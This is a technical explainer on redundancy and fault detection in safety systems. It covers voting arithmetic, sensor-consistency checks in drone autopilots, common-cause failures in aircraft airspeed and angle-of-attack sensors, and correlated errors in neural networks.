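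If λT is small, the chance that a channel has failed by time t after its last test is about λt. That chance climbs from zero to λT over the test interval, so it averages λT/2. A 1oo2 arrangement fails only if both channels fail, which has a chance of (λt)² and averages (λT)²/3. A 2oo2 arrangement fails if either channel does, so the chance is about 2λt and averages λT. A 2oo3 arrangement fails if both channels in any of its three pairs fail, which has a chance of 3(λt)² and averages (λT)².

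The table compares these approximations with Kenexis' worked example, whose figures are consistent with λT = 0.066, or about one hidden fault per channel every fifteen test intervals.

| Notation | Channels that must permit motion | Average PFD | PFD in the example | Rate of false shutdowns in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | The only one | λT/2 | 0.033 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1oo2 | Both | (λT)²/3 | 0.0014 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
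| 2oo2 | Either | λT | 0.066 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2oo3 | Any two | (λT)² | 0.0043 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

Kenexis gives no unit for the last column. If the rates are per hour, 1oo2 causes a false shutdown about once in 13 years and 2oo2 about once in 39,000 years. The second figure is not a believable forecast, because a single event that upsets both channels would almost certainly happen sooner.

Squaring the single-channel average to get the 1oo2 figure gives (λT)²/4, which is a quarter too low. If engineers test both channels on the same day, both are most likely to have failed late in the same interval, and squaring the average doesn't account for this overlap. Lundteigen and Rausand give a correction factor for this error in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, which is 4/3 for two channels.

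The test interval matters as much as the vote. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a component with two hidden faults per million hours and one test a year. On average, about 56 years would pass before a test found a fault, yet the component's average PFD is 0.0088. Two such components would have a PFD of about 0.0001 if connected as 1oo2 and 0.0175 if connected as 2oo2. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) reproduces the standard's bands for safety integrity levels 1 to 4, where 4 is the most demanding. Judged by PFD alone, the single component falls in level 2, while the pair falls in level 3 as 1oo2 and level 1 as 2oo2.

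These formulas are simplified. PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), from a trade magazine for the refining industry, prints them with a warning not to use them for real calculations. The fuller versions that the 61508 Association explains add repair times and shared causes of failure. Its worked example has three pressure sensors in a 2oo3 arrangement, a logic unit and two shut-off valves, either of which can close the pipe. The valves account for 0.00105 of the total PFD of 0.00129, so better voting among the sensors would hardly improve the system. Similarly, a third scanner does little for a robot arm with an unreliable brake.

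The approximations also assume that each test finds every hidden fault. When the 61508 Association assumed instead that tests find 85% to 98% of them, depending on the part, the system's calculated risk reduction factor fell from 717 to 295.

### Agreement should guard the dangerous action

We have assumed so far that stopping is safe. For a moving robot arm it usually is, so the channels should have to agree before the arm moves or keeps moving. For a drone in flight, the dangerous action is cutting the motors, so the channels should instead have to agree before the drone does that.

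Suppose a drone has three channels that detect the ground, and their errors are independent. On each flight, each channel has a 0.01 chance of indicating ground while the drone is in the air and a 0.02 chance of missing the landing. If all three must indicate ground before the motors stop, the chance of the motors stopping in mid-air is 0.000001 per flight, but the propellers keep turning after about 6% of landings.

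If the designer instead copies the robot arm's rule and lets the motors run only while all three channels indicate flight, one wrong channel cuts the motors. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99³, or 0.0297, which is almost 30,000 times the risk under the first rule and about three times the risk with a single channel. Each channel added under this seemingly cautious rule makes the drone more likely to fall. A fourth would raise the chance to 0.039.

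Designers can make the same mistake in the wiring. A circuit that stops the machine when a cable comes loose protects people near a robot arm, but it would make a flying drone crash. A drone's designer wants a circuit that cuts power to the motors only when several switches close.

The action that needs guarding can also change within one job. Before take-off, starting the propellers could injure someone nearby, so all channels should have to permit the start. Once the drone is in the air, cutting the motors becomes the dangerous action, and after landing, starting them is dangerous again. The software therefore has to determine the phase of flight from sensor data, and the MK30 drones fell because their software got the phase wrong.

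For some actions, acting needlessly and failing to act are both dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that fires during normal driving, and an airbag that doesn't fire in a crash is no better. Automatic braking is similar, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Werling and colleagues consider two-of-three voting a suitable compromise in many such cases, because one sensor's error can neither cause the braking nor prevent it. The Mobileye paper also uses a majority, treating a situation as safe if most subsystems rate it as not dangerous.

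A designer can also split the action into steps and set a different threshold for each. A car might ease off the accelerator when one channel detects a pedestrian and brake fully only when two do. A false alarm from one channel would slow the car slightly instead of causing a rear-end collision, but the car would not brake fully for a pedestrian whom only one channel detects.

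## How does a machine find out that a channel is wrong?

A majority vote can override a faulty channel without anyone noticing the fault. But the all-channels rule requires every channel to be healthy, so the machine needs tests to distinguish working channels from broken ones. The simplest tests confirm only that a channel is sending data. Stricter ones compare its values with physical limits, another channel or a prediction. Each kind of test misses faults that another might catch.

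### Self-tests and heartbeat signals

A heartbeat is a message that a component sends at fixed intervals while it is running. If the next message does not arrive in time, the receiving computer treats the channel as lost. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, similarly ignores any satellite receiver that has sent no data for two seconds. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in that time, so the time limit has to suit the machine's speed. Designers often number the messages too, because a faulty computer may keep resending an old one.

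A heartbeat signal shows that the electronics are running, but not that the measurement is right. A self-test checks the sensor's response to a known input. Many accelerometer chips, for example, can push their sensing mass with an electric force, which should change the output by a known amount. This test catches a jammed mass, but not a chip mounted at an angle. Similarly, the miscalibrated vane on the Lion Air 737 MAX passed its electrical check. Safety certification quantifies such gaps with diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that a system's own tests detect.

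### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects values that are physically impossible or implausible. *Pre-Arm Safety Checks*, a page in the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes several. By default, the autopilot will not start the motors if its circuit board receives less than 4.3 or more than 5.8 volts, or if the compass measures a magnetic field that is too strong or too weak, perhaps because of metal nearby.

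A rate check rejects a reading if the value has changed faster than a set limit. If the warehouse robot drives at no more than 2 m/s and measures its position ten times a second, its position can change by at most 0.2 metres between measurements, so a jump of three metres must be an error. The same limit would be dangerous for the distance to the nearest obstacle, because a person who steps out from behind a shelf can shorten that distance by three metres at once, and the robot must not discard that reading.

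Too little change can also reveal a fault. The last digits of most sensor readings vary even when nothing moves, so fifty identical readings in a row suggest a frozen signal. This test doesn't work for a sensor that rounds its values coarsely, because it may correctly return the same number for hours.

### Comparing two channels

Any comparison of two channels needs an allowed difference and a maximum time for which the readings may exceed it, as in the redesigned MCAS. Suppose two scanners measure the distance to the same wall, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 metres. If the robot stops whenever the readings differ by more than half a metre, it will stop in about four of every 10,000 comparisons even when both scanners are working properly. At ten comparisons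 a second, that is about 15 needless stops an hour.

If the robot stops only after three excessive differences in a row, needless stops fall to about one in 47 years of operation. That figure optimistically assumes that successive errors are independent, but even a much worse figure would be a large improvement. Waiting for the third difference delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, in which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 40 centimetres.

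The comparison misses errors smaller than the allowed difference and errors that pass quickly. It also misses two wrong sensors that agree.

When channels disagree, comparing them shows that there is a fault but not which channel has it. If one scanner measures 4 metres to the wall and another measures 9, either could be wrong. If a third measures 4.1 metres, the scanner that measured 9 is the faulty one, provided that only one of the three has failed. The 9 could be right only if both of the other scanners had failed.

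A machine that can safely stop can do so as soon as two channels disagree, without identifying which one is wrong, so two channels are enough for the all-channels rule to work. A machine that has to keep going must decide which reading to use, which requires a third source of information.

### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

The third source can be a calculation instead of a sensor. A robot that was at 10 metres half a second ago and has been driving at 2 m/s should now be at about 11 metres. If one position sensor reads 11.1 metres and another reads 16, the second is probably faulty.

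The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for such predictions, predicts the next measurement from its current estimate and a model of how the machine moves. When the measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it, then repeats both steps. It also calculates how uncertain each prediction is, which allows a test that uses the actual readings. The variance formula for combining two sensors ignores them.

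Let z be the measurement, ẑ the predicted measurement, P the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor's random error. If the prediction and the sensor have independent errors, the expected variance of the gap between them is P + R. The test value is

q = (z − ẑ)² / (P + R).

If the sensor is healthy and the errors follow the bell curve, q follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and is below 3.84 in 95% of cases. Suppose the gap is 3 metres, P is 0.75 m² and R is 0.25 m². The expected variance is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 m², so q is 3²/1 = 9. This is above 3.84, so the filter rejects the measurement. A healthy sensor would produce a value this large about once in 370 measurements.

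For several measurements at once, the filter uses a matrix version of the same formula and a higher threshold (7.81 for three measurements).

At the 95% level, the filter also rejects one healthy measurement in twenty, or one every two seconds at ten measurements a second. Designers can use a wider limit, which PX4 lets them set for each type of sensor as a number of standard deviations. With a limit of five, the threshold for q is 25, and the filter would accept the 3-metre gap.

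### How a slow drift passes the test

Each accepted measurement changes the estimate that the next prediction starts from, so a sensor that drifts slowly can pull the prediction along with it.

Suppose the robot is standing still, but its position sensor drifts by 0.15 metres per measurement. With the variances above, the filter moves its estimate P/(P + R), or 75%, of the way towards each measurement. A quarter of the gap remains, and the next measurement adds 0.15 metres of drift, so the gap before each update settles at 0.2 metres (0.05 left over plus 0.15 of new drift). Leaving random noise aside, q stays at 0.04, far below 3.84. After 200 measurements the sensor is 30 metres off, and the estimate is off by the same amount to within a few centimetres. If the sensor had jumped 30 metres at once, q would have been 900.

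Averaging the gaps helps, because a healthy sensor's gaps are positive as often as negative. The average of 100 independent gaps, each with a variance of 1 m², has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A steady gap of 0.2 metres is then two standard deviations from zero, just enough to fail a test at the 95% level. But by then the estimate is about 15 metres off.

Drift is much easier to detect when the machine's true movement is known. While a drone is stationary on the ground, PX4 requires the horizontal position from its satellite receiver to drift by less than 0.1 m/s. At ten measurements a second, the sensor in the example drifts by 1.5 m/s, so it would fail this check. In flight, a better safeguard is a prediction that doesn't use the suspect sensor.

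### The prediction can be wrong too

When a measurement differs greatly from the prediction, either one could be wrong, just as when two sensors disagree. In an example from PX4, a drone climbs a slope at a constant height above the ground. Its range finder correctly measures a constant distance to the ground, but its accelerometers register a climb. Because the filter assumes flat ground, it may reject the range finder's correct readings.

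If the range finder is the only active source of height data, PX4 resets its height estimate to match the range finder after five seconds of inconsistent data. If another source of height is active, PX4 marks the range finder as faulty and continues with the other source. Resetting makes sense if the prediction is wrong, since otherwise the filter could reject good data indefinitely. But if a drone with no other active height source were flying at 66 metres and its range finder began to read zero, the filter would reject the false value for a few seconds and then accept it.

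A prediction also needs a trustworthy starting point. According to PX4's documentation, the autopilot cannot automatically detect faulty satellite data during startup, because it has nothing to compare the data with. The operator has to notice the wrong position on the map.

### Blocked and dazzled cameras

A camera with mud on its lens still sends 30 images a second, all with valid pixel values, so it passes a heartbeat test and a simple range check. Software can instead look for signs of a bad image. Mud, fog and condensation reduce the number of sharp edges, while low sun turns a large share of the pixels white. Neither sign is conclusive, because a working camera that faces a plain white wall also produces images with few edges and may look blocked.

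Movement provides a better test. When the robot drives forward, the image of its surroundings should change at a rate that fits its wheel speed, while a patch of mud on the lens stays in the same place in the image. PX4 uses this to detect an object, such as a parcel, that blocks a drone's range finder. It compares how fast the measured distance changes with the estimated vertical speed. If the two don't fit, it rejects the range finder until they fit again for at least a second while the drone climbs or descends at 0.5 m/s or more. The check runs only when the drone isn't moving horizontally and uses another source as its primary measure of height.

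The movement test has a similar weakness for a camera, because it provides little information while the robot is standing still, which is when the robot has to decide whether it may start. Comparing the camera with a second sensor can help then. If the scanner detects a pallet directly ahead and the camera channel detects nothing, one of them is faulty. The comparison doesn't work for objects that only the camera can detect, such as the forklift's raised tines.

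Partial blockage is harder still to detect. A raindrop that covers two per cent of the image may hide a distant pedestrian but barely change the averages for the whole image. Software can test small regions separately, but then it has many more chances to raise a false alarm. The warning must also come early enough to be useful, an issue US regulators have raised about Tesla's handling of poor visibility.

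### How many bad sensors can a system withstand?

The comparison of three scanners assumed a single fault. Control theorists have studied the general case, in which any s unidentified sensors may give arbitrary false values (here s is a number of sensors, not the chance of a needless refusal). Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, analysed this case for linear systems, in which the next state and the sensor readings are weighted sums of the current state's variables. They drew on the theory of error correction, which recovers a message after some of its symbols have changed.

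Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, expressed the condition in terms of observability. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its sensor readings over some period. To recover the state when any s sensors may be corrupted, the system must remain observable whichever 2s sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) adds that this condition is also sufficient when there is no noise.

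The factor of two arises because two explanations can fit the same data. Take s = 1, and suppose that without sensors A and B the machine could not tell whether the robot is at 4 metres or at 9. A reads 4 and B reads 9. The robot could be at 4 metres with B corrupted, or at 9 metres with A corrupted. Each explanation needs only one bad sensor, and the other sensors fit both, so no calculation can choose between them. With s bad sensors, each explanation can involve a different set of s, which makes 2s in all. If the remaining sensors alone always determine the state, two such explanations cannot both fit.

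Whether a robot can withstand a bad sensor depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. For a robot moving along an aisle at constant speed, the state is its position and speed. Successive readings from one position sensor determine both, but a wheel encoder with an unknown starting point gives only the speed. A robot with three position sensors can withstand one bad sensor, because the state can still be determined after any two are removed. A robot with two position sensors and an encoder cannot, because removing both position sensors leaves its position unknown. If the two position sensors always differ by five metres, the encoder's readings can't be used to tell which is right.

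The encoder would still help with many real faults. If one position reading began to drift while the other still matched the measured speed, the drifting sensor would probably be the faulty one. The 2s condition covers the worst possible false values, including those an attacker might choose, so a machine that does not meet it may still locate most ordinary faults.

Detecting that a sensor is wrong takes fewer sensors than determining the true state. Bad sensors can escape notice only if their false values fit another state that the remaining sensors cannot distinguish from the true one. This is impossible for up to s bad sensors if the system stays observable after any s sensors are removed. The robot with two position sensors and an encoder meets this weaker condition for s = 1, so it can always detect one bad sensor and stop. With identical position sensors, a machine needs s + 1 of them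 to detect a fault and stop (three if two can be bad), and 2s + 1 to determine its position despite the fault (five if two can be bad).

Shoukry and Tabuada point out that no design can withstand the corruption of half or more of its sensors. They also note that someone has to check every combination, which means 38,760 sets of six for 20 sensors of which three may be bad. Noise weakens the guarantee because a small false value can be mistaken for ordinary error. Real robots are also rarely linear, but *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends to nonlinear systems the definition of observability without some of the sensors.

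### What two drone autopilots check before take-off

ArduPilot and PX4 combine most of these methods. Both estimate the drone's position, speed and tilt with an extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear systems. Both also prevent the drone from "arming" (enabling its motors) if certain checks fail. Many drones carry two or three inertial measurement units (IMUs), each with accelerometers to measure acceleration and gyroscopes to measure rotation. The table gives the main comparisons from the ArduPilot page and PX4's *QGroundControl Flight-Readiness Status*.

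| What the autopilot compares | ArduPilot refuses to arm if | PX4 refuses to arm if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerometers | Two differ by 0.75 m/s² | IMUs differ by more than an adjustable limit, or the estimated constant error exceeds 0.3 m/s² |
| Gyroscopes | Two differ by at least 5 degrees a second | IMUs differ by more than an adjustable limit, or the estimated constant error exceeds 10 degrees a second |
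| Compasses | Their angles or field strengths disagree | They differ by more than an adjustable limit |
| Two satellite receivers | Their positions differ by 50 m or more | No such comparison listed |
| Satellite data and the filter | Their positions differ by at least 10 m | The gap between measured and predicted velocity is excessive |

ArduPilot uses the same four numerical limits for multicopters as for underwater vehicles, and some of them are quite loose. On a level surface, tilting an accelerometer by a little over four degrees changes its horizontal reading by 0.75 m/s². A gyroscope error just under 5 degrees a second would, if uncorrected, turn the estimated heading by 90 degrees in about 18 seconds. In flight, the filter estimates each gyroscope's constant error and subtracts it.

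ArduPilot also will not arm if even one accelerometer or gyroscope is sending no data, however many others are working. On the ground it therefore applies something close to the all-channels rule, where a needless refusal only delays the flight. Operators can skip individual checks by changing a setting, though according to the manual they should never do so except for bench testing. PX4 is less strict about satellite data. By default it gives a warning but allows arming when the satellite signal fails its quality checks, even in flight modes that need a global position.

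A drone that passes these checks may still have a faulty sensor. A barometer stuck at ground pressure gives the correct reading until take-off, as does an airspeed sensor stuck at zero until the aircraft moves. The check results also go out of date once the drone is in the air. According to PX4's *SensorPreflightMag (UORB message)*, the autopilot stops updating the pre-flight measure of disagreement between compasses after arming.

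### Switching between estimators in flight

Drone autopilots use the most consistent set of sensors. ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* describes running a separate filter, or "lane", for each IMU. One lane controls the drone while the others run in the background. Each lane gets an error score based on the gaps between its predictions and its measurements. The autopilot switches to another lane if that lane's accumulated score is better than the active lane's by more than a set threshold. A lower threshold makes it switch sooner, and according to the manual, a badly chosen threshold could lead to the loss of the vehicle.

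By default, all the lanes use the same satellite receiver, barometer, compass and airspeed sensor. If the barometer gives a wrong reading, every lane uses it, so switching lanes doesn't help. The operator can turn on a setting called affinity, which assigns different sensors to different lanes if the drone has more than one of a given type.

ArduPilot tested affinity in simulation with a plane that had two lanes. When the active lane's airspeed sensor stuck at a constant value, the autopilot switched lanes after the plane sped up. When a barometer stuck, it switched after the plane climbed. A plane in steady level flight might therefore carry such a fault for a long time. These were single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the autopilot would switch correctly. The score is also relative, so the autopilot picks the better of two lanes even if both are bad.

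PX4 normally runs a single filter and chooses the sensors before their data reach it. According to its documentation, this protects against a sensor that stops sending data, but not against one whose data are too inaccurate for the filter and flight controls to handle. Operators can instead run one filter for every combination of IMU and compass. Two of each gives four filters, and four of each, the maximum, would give 16 if the computer could run them all. PX4 selects the combination with the most consistent data, which lets it isolate a stuck sensor or a sudden change in an IMU's constant error. With three or more IMUs, it can isolate a bad gyroscope faster because it can compare each with the median.

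Some checks consider both the size and the duration of an error, so they react sooner to a large error than to a small one. The *Parameter Reference* for version 1.12 of the PX4 autopilot describes an airspeed check that adds up the excess over a threshold as time passes. If the limit on this total were 5 units, an excess of 1 unit would trigger the alarm after five seconds and an excess of 5 units after one second.

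The component that selects a filter can also fail. In *Multi EKF disaster*, a thread on PX4's user forum, an operator describes a quadcopter running version 1.13.3 with three IMUs, two compasses and therefore six filters. According to the operator, the drone was hovering steadily when the autopilot switched to a filter that estimated the drone was upside down. It flipped and crashed, although four other filters agreed with one another. Someone who looked at the flight log found the repeated switching strange, but nobody in the thread established a cause, and this is only one user's account of one crash. If the selector was at fault, more IMUs and filters would not have prevented the crash.

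## What if one cause disables several channels at once?

The voting arithmetic assumed that channels fail independently, so two channels that each fail with probability p fail together with probability p². If each channel misses one hazard in a thousand, both miss the same hazard only one time in a million. This assumption does not hold for common-cause failures, in which one event or design flaw disables or corrupts several channels at once. Even very rare common-cause failures can be more frequent than independent failures that happen to coincide.

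### The case for multiplying

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from the chip-maker Intel and its company Mobileye, Weast (2020) uses this multiplication to argue that developers can prove a driverless car safe. He objects to designs that merge cameras, radar and lidar into a single sensing channel, because mud on one lens may disable a system that relies on all three. He proposes two subsystems, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car by itself. He puts a human driver's chance of causing an injury accident at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each subsystem were only as safe as a human driver, he calculates, both would fail together with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, 50,000 times lower.

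Using two independent subsystems is attractive mainly because it makes the car easier to test. Weast wants a dangerous sensing failure no more than once in 10⁷ hours, but he considers it infeasible to demonstrate this for the whole car, which would take at least ten million hours of driving. Each subsystem needs to fail no more than once in 10⁴ hours, and a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate that in a few months. Multiplying the two figures gives one failure in 10⁸ hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own figure of one human accident in 50,000 hours, it is 2,000 times safer.

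The multiplication also relies on an unstated assumption about how long a failure lasts, because 10⁴ hours times 10⁴ hours gives square hours. If each subsystem fails λ times an hour and each failure lasts τ hours, two independent failures overlap about 2λ²τ times an hour. With λ = 10⁻⁴ and failures that last an hour, they overlap about once in 50 million hours. If each failure lasts a day because nobody notices it, they overlap about once in 2 million hours, which misses Weast's target. Even independent channels need health tests that detect failures quickly.

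Weast has some reasons to expect that the two subsystems will seldom fail together. Cameras and radar work on different physical principles, and both subsystems would have to miss the same object at the same moment. But he asserts their independence without measuring it. Both are on the same car in the same weather, and they may share a power supply, a clock or the high-definition map that he mentions among a typical car's inputs.

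### The beta-factor model

Engineers of industrial safety systems often account for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It divides each channel's failures into two groups. A share β has a cause that strikes the other channels too, and the remaining share, 1 − β, occurs independently. Two channels then fail together with a probability of about

((1 − β)p)² + βp.

The first term is the probability that all channels fail at once by coincidence, and the second is the probability that a shared cause disables them all. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the total is about 0.000051, roughly fifty times what it would be if the channels failed independently. The table gives the number of times all channels fail together per million demands, if each channel fails 1,000 times.

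| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 100.8 | 100.0 |

Adding more channels of the same kind cannot bring the probability of joint failure below βp. At a β of 5%, a third channel removes less than 2% of the joint failures, while halving β removes about half of them.

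A β of 5% would undo most of Weast's gain. His two subsystems would fail together about once in 200,000 hours, which is four times better than his human driver rather than 2,000 times better. If each subsystem fails once in 10⁴ hours, β would have to be below 0.1% to reach his target of 10⁷ hours. The checklist in the industrial standard IEC 61508-6 gives redundant sensors a β between 1% and 10%, depending on how well the designer has separated them.

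Shared failures also weaken the all-channels rule. For the warehouse robot's three channels, which each miss 1% of hazards, a β of 5% raises the missed hazards under that rule from one per million to about 500 per million. Under two-of-three voting, they rise from about 300 per million to about 770. The all-channels rule therefore still prevents almost as many misses relative to two-of-three voting, about 270 per million instead of about 300, but the robot is far less safe than it would be if its channels failed independently.

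Some shared failures are harmless to a machine that can stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. If a flat battery disables all of the robot's sensors, the robot stands still. The dangerous shared failures are those that make several channels wrongly permit a movement, so designers need to estimate β for those faults in particular.

The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, whereas a real cause may disable only two out of three. Shared failures are rare, so few operators have recorded enough of them to measure β for their own machines.

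### Ice in three airspeed probes

The Airbus A330 has three systems for measuring airspeed, which "function independently of each other", according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator. Each system has its own computer and its own Pitot probe, a tube that faces the airflow and measures its pressure. Three separate units control the probes' heating.

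Air France flight 447 was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when its airspeed measurements began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had obstructed the probes. Such crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, they build up inside and the measured pressure falls. All three probes flew through the same cloud, and separate heating controls could not help when there was more ice than the heaters could melt. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

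In BEA's example, an A330 flying at an indicated 272 knots would show only 97 knots with a blocked probe. The computer also uses the false pressure to calculate altitude, air temperature and wind, so those values become wrong too. Ground speed comes from inertial sensors and stays at 431 knots, while the calculated true airspeed drops from 461 knots to 182. A headwind of 30 knots therefore appears as a tailwind of 249. The altitude, temperature and wind readings cannot confirm the airspeed, because they all partly depend on the same probe. But an absurd wind reading is a useful warning, because it is calculated partly from ground speed, which ice in the probe does not affect.

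The flight control computers normally use the median of the three airspeeds. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two differ too much, they reject both. They also check whether the chosen airspeed has fallen by more than 30 knots in one second. This check doesn't need a working channel for comparison, so it can catch three probes that fail together, but it would miss a slower fall in all three.

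On flight 447 the checks detected the problem. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections against a stall. The pilots then made inputs that destabilised the aircraft, did not link the lost airspeeds to the right procedure and never diagnosed the stall that followed. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first wrong readings, and all 228 people on board died. BEA attributed the crash to the crew's response as well as to the common cause that removed the airspeed data.

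### Two frozen sensors against one good one

Six months earlier, ice had caused a failure that the monitoring did not catch. BEA's *Information Sheet I* describes XL Airways Germany flight 888T, a check flight on 27 November 2008 before an Airbus A320 went back to its owner. BEA's full report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), explains that workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage three days before the flight without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise. Albright reproduces these findings on his aviation website.

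Ice stopped the two sensors within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both readings were normal for cruising flight and nearly equal, so the monitoring gave no warning. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the crew did not know the sensors were blocked.

The pilots then tested the function that keeps the aircraft from stalling. Airbus's manual for such checks specifies 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised the test at about 3,000. They let the aircraft slow down and waited for the function to act. Two sensors were stuck at a cruising angle, so it could not work properly. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, which showed that the third sensor was still working. The crew lost control during the recovery, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died.

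The cockpit had displayed one clue, a message to check the aircraft's weight. The aircraft calculates its weight twice, once from the angle of attack and once from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The frozen sensors made the two results diverge, which triggered the message. This comparison worked because the ice had not affected the fuel figures. But the message mentioned the weight, not the sensors, and the crew did not notice it.

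The same kind of failure recurred in November 2014 on an Airbus A321 that had left Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the interim report of Germany's air accident investigator (BFU, 2015), the software compared each sensor's value with the mean of all three and rejected any channel that was too far from that mean. As long as the first two channels passed, the software used only those two to control the aircraft.

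This comparison favours any two sensors that agree. Suppose two frozen sensors indicate 4.5 degrees and a working one indicates 1.5. The mean is 3.5, so each frozen sensor is 1 degree away from it and the working one is 2 degrees away. When two sensors agree, the third is always twice as far from the mean as they are, so it reaches the limit first. On the A321, the computers rejected the working sensor about a minute after the aircraft started to dive.

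The stall protection caused the dive. It intervenes at a lower angle as the aircraft gets faster, and that angle had dropped below the one at which the two sensors were stuck. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. The crew levelled off at 27,000 feet but had to keep pulling on the control stick. Technicians on the ground looked at the sensor values and suggested that two of them might be frozen. When the crew switched off one of the two affected channels, the flight controls changed to a mode without the protection, and the aircraft landed safely.

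Ice therefore disabled the protection in 2008 and triggered it needlessly in 2014. A majority vote would not have helped in either case, because the majority was wrong. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation requires airlines to replace the flight computers on this family of Airbus aircraft with a version that better detects blocked angle-of-attack sensors, including several blocked at once. The problem extends beyond angle-of-attack sensors. EASA, describing a research project on air data, says that certified monitoring still relies mainly on consistency tests, cross-checks, built-in tests and inspection, and that existing checks have missed failures with a common cause.

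### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software faults, like water and ice, can disable several channels at once, even if different people write the software for each channel. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. They ran every version on a million random inputs. Most of the versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On some inputs, eight versions failed.

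The experiment shows that keeping programmers apart doesn't guarantee independent errors, though combining their versions may still prevent many failures. The experiment used students and a single problem, so the factor of ten can't be generalized.

One reason sensors fail together is that some conditions are hard for all of them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in ten in thick fog, and that 1% of encounters happen in fog. Suppose their errors are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses about 0.11% of pedestrians overall. If their errors were also independent overall, both would miss the same pedestrian about 1.2 times in a million encounters. The true figure is about 100 in a million, because nearly all the misses happen in fog, where both sensors are weak.

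In this example, p² is wrong by a factor of about 80 because fog makes both sensors worse, even though no single fault disables both. A developer who tested mostly in clear weather would not discover this error.

### Correlated errors in neural networks

Driverless cars use neural networks to interpret sensor data, so their errors matter as much as the sensors' faults. Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly such errors coincide. They used the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two networks always fail on the same inputs. When p is small, the chance that both networks fail is about

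ρp + p².

The correlation ρ has almost the same effect here as β. At ρ = 0.01, a value the paper describes as rare in nature, adding a second network reduces failures by a factor of at most 100, however reliable each network is.

The researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.66, while a different network design made almost no difference. But the networks with separate data were less accurate. The published figures imply that both networks failed on about 6.5% of the letters whether or not they shared training data, and that joint failures on photographs rose from about 22% to 26% when the data was separate.

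Training the networks to avoid each other's mistakes involved a similar tradeoff. A mild version improved the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point. A strong version brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

Among the images that the networks classified with the most confidence, the correlation between their errors was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. There may have been few such errors, and wrong labels in the data could explain some of them. Still, a machine that acts whenever two networks are both highly confident would remain exposed to errors they share.

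Different views of the same object helped more. In a further test, five networks each classified a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five still failed together on about 3% of the digits, compared with the 0.1% or so that their individual accuracies would imply if their errors were independent. These networks and images are far simpler than anything in a car, and the paper warns that its findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. The findings are a reason to measure independence in a real system before relying on it, but they do not provide an estimate of that system's β.

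Correlation between failures is hard to measure. If a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100 million trials, a direct test needs about 300 million trials without a failure. With two independent networks, each must fail at most once in 10,000 trials, which takes about 37,000 trials per network to show. But the developer must also show that the correlation is no larger than about 0.0001. By the paper's formula, this takes about 270 million trials even if the true correlation is zero, nearly as many as the direct test.

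This is a serious problem for Weast's test plan. His fleet of 100 cars could show in a few months how reliable each subsystem is, but not that the two subsystems fail independently. He would need another argument for that, such as an analysis of everything they share.

### Deliberate interference

An attacker can create a common cause on purpose. Published security research shows that interfering with one sensor can mislead a system that fuses several, and that an attacker can also mislead several sensors at once. The beta-factor model is little help here because it treats failures as chance events, whereas an attacker who can influence two channels will choose to do so at the same time.

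Under the all-channels rule, an attacker who wanted the warehouse robot to drive into a person would have to deceive every channel that can detect the person. A fused estimate offers less protection if it gives most of the weight to one sensor. But the all-channels rule also makes the machine easier to stop, since disturbing any one channel is enough. A sudden stop is mostly a nuisance in a warehouse, but it puts a car on a motorway in danger.

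### Reducing what the channels share

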